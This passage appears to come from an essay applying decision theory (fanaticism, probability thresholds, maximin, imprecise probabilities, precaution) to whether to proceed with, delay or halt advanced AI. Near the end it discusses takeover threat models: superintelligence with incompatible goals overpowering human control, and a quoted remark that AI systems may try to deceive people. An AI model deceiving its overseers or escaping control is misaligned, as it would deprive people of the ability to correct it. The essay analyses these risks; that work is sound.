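Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the first. On a timid theory, at least one of the trades is not worth making, however many years the devil added. An intransitive theory ranks each new ticket above the one it replaces, but still ranks the first ticket above the last. Someone who followed such a theory might pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the original ticket back.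 A similar chain exists for harms, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

### Accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes someone with $2,000 to give away. The money could buy bednets that are certain to save one life, or fund research with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, because every way of avoiding that conclusion has worse implications.

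Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Wilkinson adds that if enough people take gambles for the common good that are each unlikely to succeed, some of them will succeed. That is true only if the gambles are independent. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that however many people paid Pascal's mugger, they would probably all get nothing, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't.

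Fanaticism also leads to paradoxes. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, saving two lives if that happens on the first flip, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected total (half of two, a quarter of four), so the total is infinite. A fanatic should therefore value this gamble above any result it could produce, and would give up however many lives it saved to play again.

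The problem is worse if rewards can be infinite. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than 100 years for certain, the same chance of living forever must be better too. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) argues that fanatics would have to spend their lives looking for slight differences in the chance of infinite value.

### Putting a ceiling on utility

The usual way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000 in the running example, a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future adds at most 0.001 to the value of proceeding. Jones's utility function already has such a limit for consumption when curvature is above 1.

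A limit on utility is plausible for one person's wealth but much less so for the number of people who live well. Suppose the utility of a world with N happy lives is N/(N + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. If the only people are 10 billion on Earth, their lives add 0.5. But if 10^24 happy aliens live in distant galaxies, the same 10 billion people add only about 10^−28. How much human extinction matters would then depend on aliens no human will ever meet. Beckstead and Thomas think that every timid theory has this kind of problem unless it discounts what happens far away.

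A ceiling on utility can also favour a tiny chance of a trivial benefit over a near-certain, enormous one. In one of Barrett's examples, you are almost certain that the world contains 10 billion people, but there is a 1 in 10^18 chance that you are alone in it. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single life if you are alone. If 10 billion lives already bring utility close enough to the ceiling, the second option has the higher expected utility.

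Avoiding fanaticism about harms would require a lower limit as well. Beyond some point, condemning another million people to lives of suffering would then hardly matter, which is even harder to believe.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating probabilities below some very small threshold as zero, whatever is at stake. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that danger. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row.

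Other arguments for rounding down, such as the one in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, rely on the poor quality of the evidence for tiny probabilities. Poor evidence is a good reason to distrust a figure such as one in a trillion, but the true probability could be higher as well as lower.

The simplest version of the rule fails because one can split any large risk into small ones. A 5% chance of extinction within a century averages about 1 in 730,000 per day, below both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. Someone who considered each day separately would ignore the danger every day, and so the whole 5%. To get below Monton's threshold, they would have to divide the century into slices of about 30 microseconds.

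"Tail discounting" avoids this problem. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so it doesn't matter how finely one divides the outcomes. But it still counts some very small probabilities. Suppose that a research project has a 1 in 10^18 chance of creating 10^27 happy lives, and that there is also a 1% chance of such a future whatever anyone does. As Barrett explains, that outcome is then no longer at the extreme end, so the rule counts in full the tiny amount the project adds to its probability.

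Barrett therefore leans most towards applying the threshold to the difference a choice makes. Kosonen shows that one version of this idea can recommend an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and humanity will last a billion years unless a space programme succeeds.

| Programme | 3% of cases | 1% of cases | 1% of cases | 95% of cases |
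| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 billion years | 5 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |
| B | 2 billion years | 2 billion | 5 billion | 1 billion |

Programme A is at least as good as Programme B in every case and better in one. But the rule ignores the chance of five billion years, which is 2% under A and 1% under B. It then compares only the chances of two billion years, which are 3% under A and 4% under B, so it favours B.

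Thresholds have other problems. Barrington (2022) objects in *Deontological decision theory* that people who ignore improbable events will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise form of the rule either gives similarly fanatical advice or leads to circular preferences. Tarsney (2023) also concludes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. Barrett replies that the best objections to moderate theories apply to fanatical ones too. I find it hard to say which side is right, and a rough threshold may still be useful as protection against muggers even if no exact version is defensible.

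### Is the risk from AI too small to count?

The main estimates of AI risk are far above any of these thresholds. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's figure. Governments also act on much less likely dangers. NASA tracks asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, although the chance of one hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million, which is one 75,000th of a 5% risk.

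Some arguments for AI safety depend on improbable futures, such as those with 10^24 people. Kosonen leaves these out by excluding space settlement and digital minds, and uses Greaves and MacAskill's guess that giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. On that guess, the donation still does more good than spending the money on bednets, which would save 2.5 lives, as long as more than 25 billion people are yet to live. With a steady population of 11 billion, that requires humanity to have a life expectancy of only 265 years.

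### One person, one programme or the whole policy?

That 1 in 10 billion is itself a tiny probability. Now suppose that the risk of extinction is 5%, that a safety programme would cut it by one part in a thousand, and that one person contributes a millionth of the programme. That person lowers the risk by

0.05 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 5 in 100 billion

or 1 in 20 billion. Whether this counts depends on the threshold and on what one applies it to.

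| Applied to | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person | 1 in 20 billion | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| The programme | 1 in 20,000 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| A policy that removes the whole risk | 1 in 20 | Count | Count | Count |

The contribution can be worthwhile even if only the 8.2 billion people alive today matter, because it saves an expected 0.41 of their lives. If the programme costs $1 billion, the person's share is $1,000, which would save about 0.25 lives if spent on bednets instead. On Kosonen's figures, AI safety spending is only a fifth as effective, so bednets would save more of the people now alive.

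People who apply the threshold to the individual can say that nobody controls what other contributors do. If the others' choices are already fixed, counting their efforts with mine doesn't make mine achieve more. I could be confident of saving someone by giving to bednets, whereas my gift to AI safety will almost certainly change nothing. Monton also stresses that we live only once, so one person can't take enough long shots to expect any of them to succeed. It's also unclear whom to include in a group. Kosonen asks whether future generations or intelligent aliens would belong, and notes that a person's duties would then depend on what choices distant strangers happen to face.

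The best argument for considering people's combined effect is that a rule for individuals can lead everyone to disaster. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many separate defence systems could try to stop. Suppose a million people each have a rocket with an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance that every rocket misses is only about 1 in 22,000. But if firing has any downside and each person uses Buffon's threshold, nobody fires and everyone dies. Voting raises the same problem, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Kosonen suggests several reasons for people to consider their combined effect. One is that a group may have a reason to act that gives each member a reason to do their part.

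More rockets make it more likely that one will hit, and a million contributions to the safety programme together lower the risk by 1 in 20,000. More payers don't make the mugger's story any more likely to be true, so considering the group doesn't commit us to paying the mugger.

Applying the threshold to each programme separately has a similar flaw. Suppose a government has 50 possible safety programmes, and each would remove a thousandth of the original 5% risk. By Buffon's threshold it should ignore every one of them, although together they would lower the risk by 1 in 400. Judging programmes separately can keep a useless one from being funded because the others are good, but the government can do that by comparing each programme's costs with its expected benefits, without treating any of the benefits as zero.

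I therefore think a threshold, if we use one at all, should apply to the whole policy. A government choosing whether to proceed, delay or halt has to consider the full 5% in any case. For individuals, the rule matters both to those who add to the danger and to those who reduce it. If a million engineers each raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 20 billion, a threshold for individuals would let them all ignore it, although together they raise the risk by 1 in 20,000.

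## How can one choose when no single probability can be defended?

A government that considers the whole risk still has to estimate how large it is. Estimates at the February 2026 summit ranged from 5% to 95%. In the running example, proceeding has the highest expected value if p is below 1/3, and halting does if p is above 3/4, so someone who can't defend a single figure for p may be unable to say which option is best by that measure. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for such cases, some of which use a range of probabilities and others none at all. These rules often give different answers.

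### Choosing without probabilities

Dominitz and Manski start by discarding dominated options, but none of the options here is dominated. Proceeding is best in the easy state, and halting is best in the hard one. Delaying beats halting in the easy state and proceeding in the hard one. On choosing among the remaining options, they cite the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that situations with a best rule are "rare and uninteresting".

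The table shows the quantities used in two of the main rules. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state.

| Option | Easy | Hard | Worst case | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay | 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

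**Maximin** selects the option with the best worst case, which is halt. Strict versions of the precautionary principle give similar advice. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* calls the rule tempting when nobody can assign probabilities, which may be true of AI, but warns of serious problems. One is that maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so it selects halt even if all the evidence suggests that the hard state is extremely improbable, as long as nobody can rule it out. It also ignores everything except each option's worst outcome, so it would still select halt if a flourishing future were worth a million instead of 100.

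**Minimax regret** picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is delay. Leonard Savage suggested this rule in 1951 because he thought maximin too pessimistic. It appeals to people who want to avoid being badly wrong in either direction, which is also an aim of robust decision making. *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) focuses on this rule, which Manski and two colleagues have also applied to climate policy. In climate policy, several models fit the data about equally well because there has been only one climate history to test them on.

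**The Hurwicz rule**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives each option's best case a weight a and its worst case the remaining weight, 1 − a. Proceed scores 100a, delay scores 80a + 40(1 − a), or 40 + 40a, and halt scores 50. Halt scores highest if a is below 1/4, delay if a is between 1/4 and 2/3, and proceed if a is above 2/3.

These thresholds mirror the earlier ones for p because, in this table, giving the best case a weight of a has the same effect as setting p to 1 − a. The weight is meant to express the decision-maker's optimism rather than the strength of the evidence, but choosing it is just as hard as choosing p.

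Decision rules that avoid probabilities don't settle the dispute about values either. Maximin selects halting whenever a world without advanced AI is worth more than 40, while minimax regret selects it only if that world is worth more than 70.

### What goes on the list

Adding an option that nobody would take can change which option minimax regret favors. Suppose a fourth option is to hand the whole economy to AI at once. It's worth 140 in the easy state and −60 in the hard one, where it leads to lasting misery. The largest regrets are now 50 for proceed, 60 for delay, 90 for halt and 110 for the new option. The new option has the largest regret, but adding it changes the choice from delay to proceed, because its high value in the easy state raises delay's largest regret above proceed's. Many people think a rejected option shouldn't have this effect.

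How we divide outcomes into states matters too. Delay's value of 40 in the hard state is the average of a success worth 80 and extinction. If we treat those two results as separate states, delay can also end in extinction.

| Option | Easy | Hard, fix found | Hard, no fix | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Delay | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
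| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Nothing about the world has changed, but minimax regret no longer ranks delay above halt. Under the Hurwicz rule, delay now scores 80a, which is less than the 100a for proceed unless a is zero. Expected value doesn't change, because it already included both results.

Adding a pandemic that would kill everyone whichever option people choose makes every worst case 0, so maximin ranks the options equally. If instead AI built now would prevent the pandemic but delayed AI would come too late, the original table gains a state in which proceed is worth 100 and the other two options are worth 0. The largest regret is still 50 for proceed but rises to 100 for delay and halt, so minimax regret picks proceed, however unlikely the pandemic is.

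Dominitz and Manski regard choosing a realistic set of states of the world as the part of a decision that needs intelligence. A good option can look dominated if the set leaves out a real possibility, and adding fanciful possibilities can keep a bad option on the list. But decision theory doesn't determine which possibilities are realistic. Deciding that resembles judging probabilities, so these rules avoid less of the original problem than they seem to.

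### Using a range of probabilities

People usually know something about p, even if they can't defend an exact figure. An imprecise probability represents this partial knowledge as a range or a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares two coins that, like the urns described earlier, differ in how much we know about them. One has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A range can show that we know more about the first coin, which a single probability of 50% for each would hide.

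Sometimes there is no more reason to choose 50% than any other probability. The philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It's hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and forecasting the effects of superintelligence may be more like this than like predicting a coin toss.

A range of probabilities can also result from precise estimates. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that advanced AI will have dangerous aims and a 50% chance that it could defeat every safeguard, but doesn't know how the two are related. The chance that both are true could be anywhere from 10% (60% + 50% − 100%) to 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives 30%, which is correct only if the two are independent.

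Ranges can represent disagreement between experts more faithfully than averages do. Suppose one expert gives each of two dangers a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the dangers independent. They put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. But the average probability of each danger is 1/2, so if the dangers were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. The averaged forecast therefore treats the dangers as linked, which neither expert believes.

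### Rules for a range

The next table applies several rules to two possible ranges for p. Delay's value in the hard state is again the average of 40.

| | p from 5% to 50% | p from 5% to 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of proceed | 50 to 95 | 10 to 95 |
| Expected value of delay | 60 to 78 | 44 to 78 |
| Expected value of halt | 50 | 50 |
| Highest lowest expected value | Delay | Halt |
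| Smallest largest regret | Proceed | Delay |
| Best for some p in the range | Proceed or delay | Any of the three |

Maxmin expected utility ranks options by the lowest expected value each could have. In this example, that always means using the highest p in the range. Raising the top of the range from 50% to 90% changes the choice from delay to halt, while changing the bottom has no effect. Mogensen (2019) objects in *Maximal cluelessness* that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. Following the rule can also lead people to pay to avoid free information.

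Minimizing the largest possible regret favors proceeding in the narrower range. Proceeding falls short of the best option by at most 10, when p is 50%, while delaying can fall short by 17, when p is 5%. A cautious government could therefore defend either option, depending on whether it fears a poor result or a large missed opportunity.

More permissive rules can allow more than one option. One allows any option that is best for at least one p in the range. Another, called maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it at every p in the range. Both rules allow proceeding and delaying under the narrower range, and every option under the wider one.

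These two rules can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose the safety work produces a fix only one time in five, so that delaying is worth 80 in the easy state and 16 in the hard one. Proceeding is then better than delaying if p is below about 56%, and halting is better than delaying if p is above about 47%. Delaying is therefore never the best option, but neither alternative beats it across the whole range from 5% to 90%, so maximality still allows it.

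An argument in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) counts against maximality in this case. A lottery with a 64% chance of selecting proceed and a 36% chance of selecting halt would have an expected value of 82 in the easy state and 18 in the hard one, which beats delay in both. That is a good reason not to delay if governments can choose by lottery, though few people would want them to decide humanity's future that way.

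Mogensen still considers maximality too plausible to dismiss, partly because it yields no preference where the evidence supports none. Troffaes finds it hard to name one correct rule. In an example with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, five rules give five different sets of bets.

Permissive rules have the advantage that better evidence can only narrow the set of acceptable options, but a wide range of probabilities may rule out nothing. These rules can also let people pass up a guaranteed gain, as Elga showed with a pair of bets. Suppose one programme gains 15 if AI is easy to make safe and loses 10 if it's hard, while a second loses 10 if it's easy and gains 15 if it's hard. Running both gains 5 in either case. But if p could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, a government could reject each programme in turn, because each has a negative expected value for some p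 in that range.

Elga concludes that probabilities should be precise. Chandler replies that a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle is compatible with at least one theory of imprecise probability. In practice, a government can often avoid the mistake by considering the two programmes together.

### When even the direction of the effects is unknown

All these rules need a value for each option in each state. The running example provides these values, but a real choice would also have effects for centuries. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when people can't tell whether such effects make an option better or worse than its alternatives.

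In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a simple form of cluelessness from a complex one. Helping an old lady across the road illustrates the simple form. Like a delay to AI, it can change which children are later born. The effects on later history could be enormous, and they are unlikely to cancel out exactly. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and not helping, and Greaves thinks people can reasonably ignore them.

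In the complex form, there are real arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Bednets save children's lives, but this might raise or lower the population in the long run, and a larger population might be good or bad. The arguments aren't symmetrical, so there's no reason to give them equal weight. A pause in AI development seems similar. It gives researchers more time for safety work, but it could let a less scrupulous government catch up.

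Mogensen compares donating to provide bednets with donating to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in extinction risk could outweigh the direct benefits of either. Nobody knows which donation would affect that risk more favourably, so someone who follows maximality need not prefer the bednets. Mogensen suspects that such a person need not prefer projects meant to reduce risks from AI either, because there is no good evidence that these projects achieve their ultimate aims.

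The running example shows how this can prevent any ranking. On the stated values, proceeding is at most 50 better or 50 worse than halting. Suppose the long-run effects of proceeding instead of halting have an expected value between −1,000 and 1,000, depending on which probabilities in the set we use. Then we couldn't tell which option is better even if we knew p exactly. If delaying has similarly uncertain effects, maximality permits all three options.

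This argument has little force for someone who counts only people alive today, because they ignore effects in later centuries. For everyone else, its force depends on how wide the set of probabilities must be. Mogensen admits that nobody can prove the set must be wide enough for the argument to work, and is inclined to think that the usual conclusions about which charities do the most good are true. But Mogensen thinks we lack a theory that supports those conclusions without understating the uncertainty.

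Greaves points out that many ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to war or have children, have the same structure. People usually make a sensible judgement and live with some arbitrariness. They may be right to do the same about AI. But permission to choose arbitrarily doesn't explain why such choices feel uncomfortable when picking between two equally good options doesn't. Greaves suggests it may be indeterminate whether each option is permissible.

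*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Lewis is more optimistic in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023), which holds that we do have a probability in complex cases, but that new evidence could easily change it. If so, we can still calculate an expected value for each option, though we should be ready to revise it.

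### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Some philosophers reject expected utility even when the probabilities are known. Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give more weight to an option's worse outcomes and less to its better ones. For an option with two possible outcomes, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

worse outcome + R(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

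where R is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. One simple choice is R(x) = x^k. If k is 1, the result is ordinary expected utility. If k is above 1, the person is risk-averse.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. One nature reserve is certain to offer 49 new species, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, but choosing the first seems reasonable. The curvature of the utility function can't explain that choice, because the hundredth species is worth as much to the birdwatcher as the first. Risk-weighted utility can explain it if k is just above 1.03.

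Applied to the running example, with extinction as a possible result of delay, the rule gives these thresholds.

| k | Proceed is best | Delay is best | Halt is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (expected utility) | p below 33% | p from 33% to 75% | p above 75% |
| 1.5 | p below 24% | p from 24% to 54% | p above 54% |
| 2 | p below 19% | p from 19% to 42% | p above 42% |

At the summit's median of 25%, even moderate risk aversion changes the best choice from proceeding to delaying. Risk aversion makes people more cautious about AI in this example because extinction is the worst outcome.

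### Can risk aversion favour extinction?

If some futures are worse than extinction, risk aversion can favor the opposite choice. Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, each valued in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A billion years of great happiness | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
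| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other futures more likely in proportion. Its expected benefit is about a billion years of extremely happy life, mostly because great happiness is 100 times as likely as misery.

A birdwatcher with k at 1.5 would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of 100 or none. The happy future now gets a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future gets a weight of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 1 in 7 million, which is almost five times as much, although it is far less likely. Preventing extinction therefore looks harmful, and an earlier end to humanity looks better than the status quo.

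Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion, and expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions instead. The result holds for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on how valuable the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements made that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, preventing extinction would again be better at a k of 1.5.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a stronger objection. People who fear a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it's better to shift probability from misery to a good future than to shift the same amount from misery to extinction. They also argue that humanity wouldn't end itself voluntarily, so trying to bring about extinction would probably involve violence and could make lasting misery more likely.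 For AI policy, this gives risk-averse people a reason to work against permanent dictatorship as well as extinction.

### Why not settle on a best guess?

Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think people should settle on one number however weak the evidence is. Greaves admits this may be the correct response to cluelessness. Using one number gives a definite answer and avoids the problem of rejecting two programmes that together guarantee a gain.

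Someone who gives a single probability can still show how weak the evidence is. In the forum discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities*, one commenter suggests adding a note on how easily the probability would change. The two coins can then have the same probability of heads, but one more toss would change our estimate much more for the untested coin. This difference can help someone decide whether to gather more evidence. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the familiar coin.

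It's also unclear how to get from a range to a best guess. In the running example, only the average p matters, because each option's expected value is linear in p. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 90%, the average is 47.5% and delay is best. But we could assume that p is as likely to lie between 5% and 10% as between 10% and 20%, and so on for each doubling. The average is then about 29%, and proceed is best. Both methods look neutral, and we can't tell from the evidence which to use.

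*Should you go with your best guess?* argues that some beliefs should remain indeterminate. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) thinks orthodox decision theory can't handle cluelessness even when imprecise probabilities aren't involved.

These objections make it hard to defend an exact figure for p, but a decision may not need one. If the evidence supports a range from 5% to 30%, proceed has the highest expected value throughout. If it supports a range from 40% to 70%, delay does. With a range from 5% to 50%, the decision depends on whether p is above 1/3. Choosing the wrong option when p is close to that threshold loses little expected value. At a p of 30%, for example, delay is worth 68 and proceed 70.

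## Do irreversible errors justify holding back?

A wrong choice near a threshold loses little expected value, but the expected value doesn't show whether anyone could correct the mistake. A country that halts AI development unnecessarily may be able to start again, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. Many people think this is a reason to hold back even when the probabilities are unclear.

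### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two influential versions of the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Under the weak version, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

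Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government can't reject AI safety rules just because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. The strong version would require companies to show that their systems are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead ask those who would restrict AI to justify their estimates of the risk. Officials have often cited a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, which counts against some critics' claim that the weak version is trivial because everybody already accepts it. With asbestos, the proof came too late to prevent much of the harm.

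### Does advanced AI meet Gardiner's conditions?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle. It recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, but only under four conditions:

- Nobody knows the odds, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
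- The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance is Gardiner's everyday example. A homeowner gives up a little money, which matters little, to rule out ruin.

Advanced AI roughly meets the condition that the odds are unknown. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable result, and the expert surveys suggest that the threat is realistic.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. People might care little about the gain if they expected AI to bring only wealth, as in Jones's model with curvature 2, but they could hardly be so indifferent if they expected it to end ageing. Halting AI would also have to guarantee an acceptable minimum, but it can't rule out nuclear war, a pandemic or a secret AI project.

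Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt only for people who think life without advanced AI is already nearly good enough and reasonably safe. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture what careful people do. Its example is navigation, where safety comes from various practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong.

### When every option is dangerous

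The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option. Building advanced AI might kill everyone, but not building it would leave people to die of diseases it might have cured.

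Defenders reply that their principle applies only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues this way about climate change. Governments waste money if they take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but much of the Earth could become uninhabitable if they fail to take necessary ones. The reply works less well for AI, because unnecessary precautions could cause deaths as well as waste money. Extinction is still the larger loss, but whether it outweighs the deaths from delay depends on how likely it is.

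*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) takes a similar view. This legal essay proposes that American agencies use quantified cost-benefit analysis to assess catastrophic risks, even threats to human survival. In one example, a drug would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of an undetected long-term danger to millions. Maximin requires regulators to reject the drug unless they first dismiss the danger as too improbable to count, and dismissing it requires a judgement of probability.

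Phillips-Robins also calls deep uncertainty, meaning having no probabilities at all, an incoherent idea for policymakers because every decision implies a bet on the odds, a point AI Impacts makes too. But a decision implies only a range of probabilities. In the running example, an official who proceeds may have no opinion on whether p is 2% or 20%.

The essay also warns against trusting the numbers too much. The largest monthly rise in American share prices in 150 years was 50.3%, but a bell curve fitted to the same data would predict a maximum of about 16%. An analyst who assumed a bell curve for catastrophes could badly underestimate the worst ones. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words as well, especially if their result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

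These objections are strong against maximin and the 1998 version of precaution. They don't settle whether to build advanced AI, because a quantified analysis can also support waiting.

### One decision or a long series?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises a different problem in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what could prevent this. They describe four "survival stories". Technical obstacles could stop people from building such AI, or society could ban it. If people build it, they could give it harmless goals or contain it with good enough safeguards.

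Precaution may not lead to the ban if a government judges each AI model separately. Suppose that each new model adds 0.1% to the risk of extinction, and that the government takes precautions against any risk above 1%. It would approve every model, even though the total risk after 100 models would be about 9.5%, far over the limit. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each model or the whole series, and that the two lead to opposite decisions. She expects politicians to take the narrower view, as they have on climate change.

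Ignoring small probabilities raised the same difficulty, and I think the answer is the same. A government that will face the decision repeatedly should judge the whole series of decisions together. It can do this by agreeing to stop at a certain level of capability, but not by approving models one at a time.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh doubts that anyone could rely on this. The accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds but not bad enough to end humanity. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. A gradual loss of control might also give no warning. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from other banks, so their growing weakness caused no failures that would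 have led to stricter rules.

### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a general principle of precaution, because they think the outcome is close to certain. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes their central claim, that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide the argument into four claims, all of which must be true:

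- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- Its goals will not be compatible with human survival.
- It will be able to overpower human control.
- The first lethal failure will be final, with no usable warning beforehand.

If each claim is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. In the running example, that probability favours delay. Halting is best only if the probability is above 75%, which requires each claim to be about 93% likely. A 95% chance of extinction requires each to be almost 99% likely.

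If extinction is nearly certain, the case for a halt depends much less on values. At a 99% risk, people alive today would live another 14 years on average if superintelligence is built, even on Bostrom's generous assumptions, compared with 40 if it isn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, also considers an "only" 10% chance of extinction. At that level, halting is best in the running example only if a world without advanced AI is worth more than 90.

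The claim that there will be no second attempt is just as important. In a 2026 post, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares superintelligence to a space probe. The Mars Observer cost $813 million and flew for 11 months, but engineers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. A valve had probably leaked, letting fuel and oxidiser collect in the pipes and explode when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the parts on Earth, but nobody could repair the probe once it was in space.

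Critics answer that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems. In the discussion of the post, one commenter quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects experiments and trial and error to provide plenty of feedback. Sam Marks, also quoted there, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Yudkowsky's defenders agree that researchers will learn from weaker systems but doubt that they will learn *enough*, because a method that controls a system too weak to kill us may fail on one that could. A commenter also points out that having only one attempt doesn't make failure likely, since both sides in a war may have a single chance and one of them often wins.

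*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp boundary between ordinary AI and superintelligence. If capabilities grow gradually, each system should resemble the previous one, and more of what researchers learn should carry over. This weakens the book's argument, but even gradual progress eventually reaches a point where people could not survive a failure. The case for holding back therefore depends mainly on how many fatal flaws people could detect before that point.

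### The decision to sign

Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to ban the development of superintelligence by treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft treaty would have countries monitor training runs that use more than 10^22 calculations and prohibit any that use more than 10^24. Barrett and colleagues examine what a government would need to understand before signing the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, and they list the harm an error on each side would cause.

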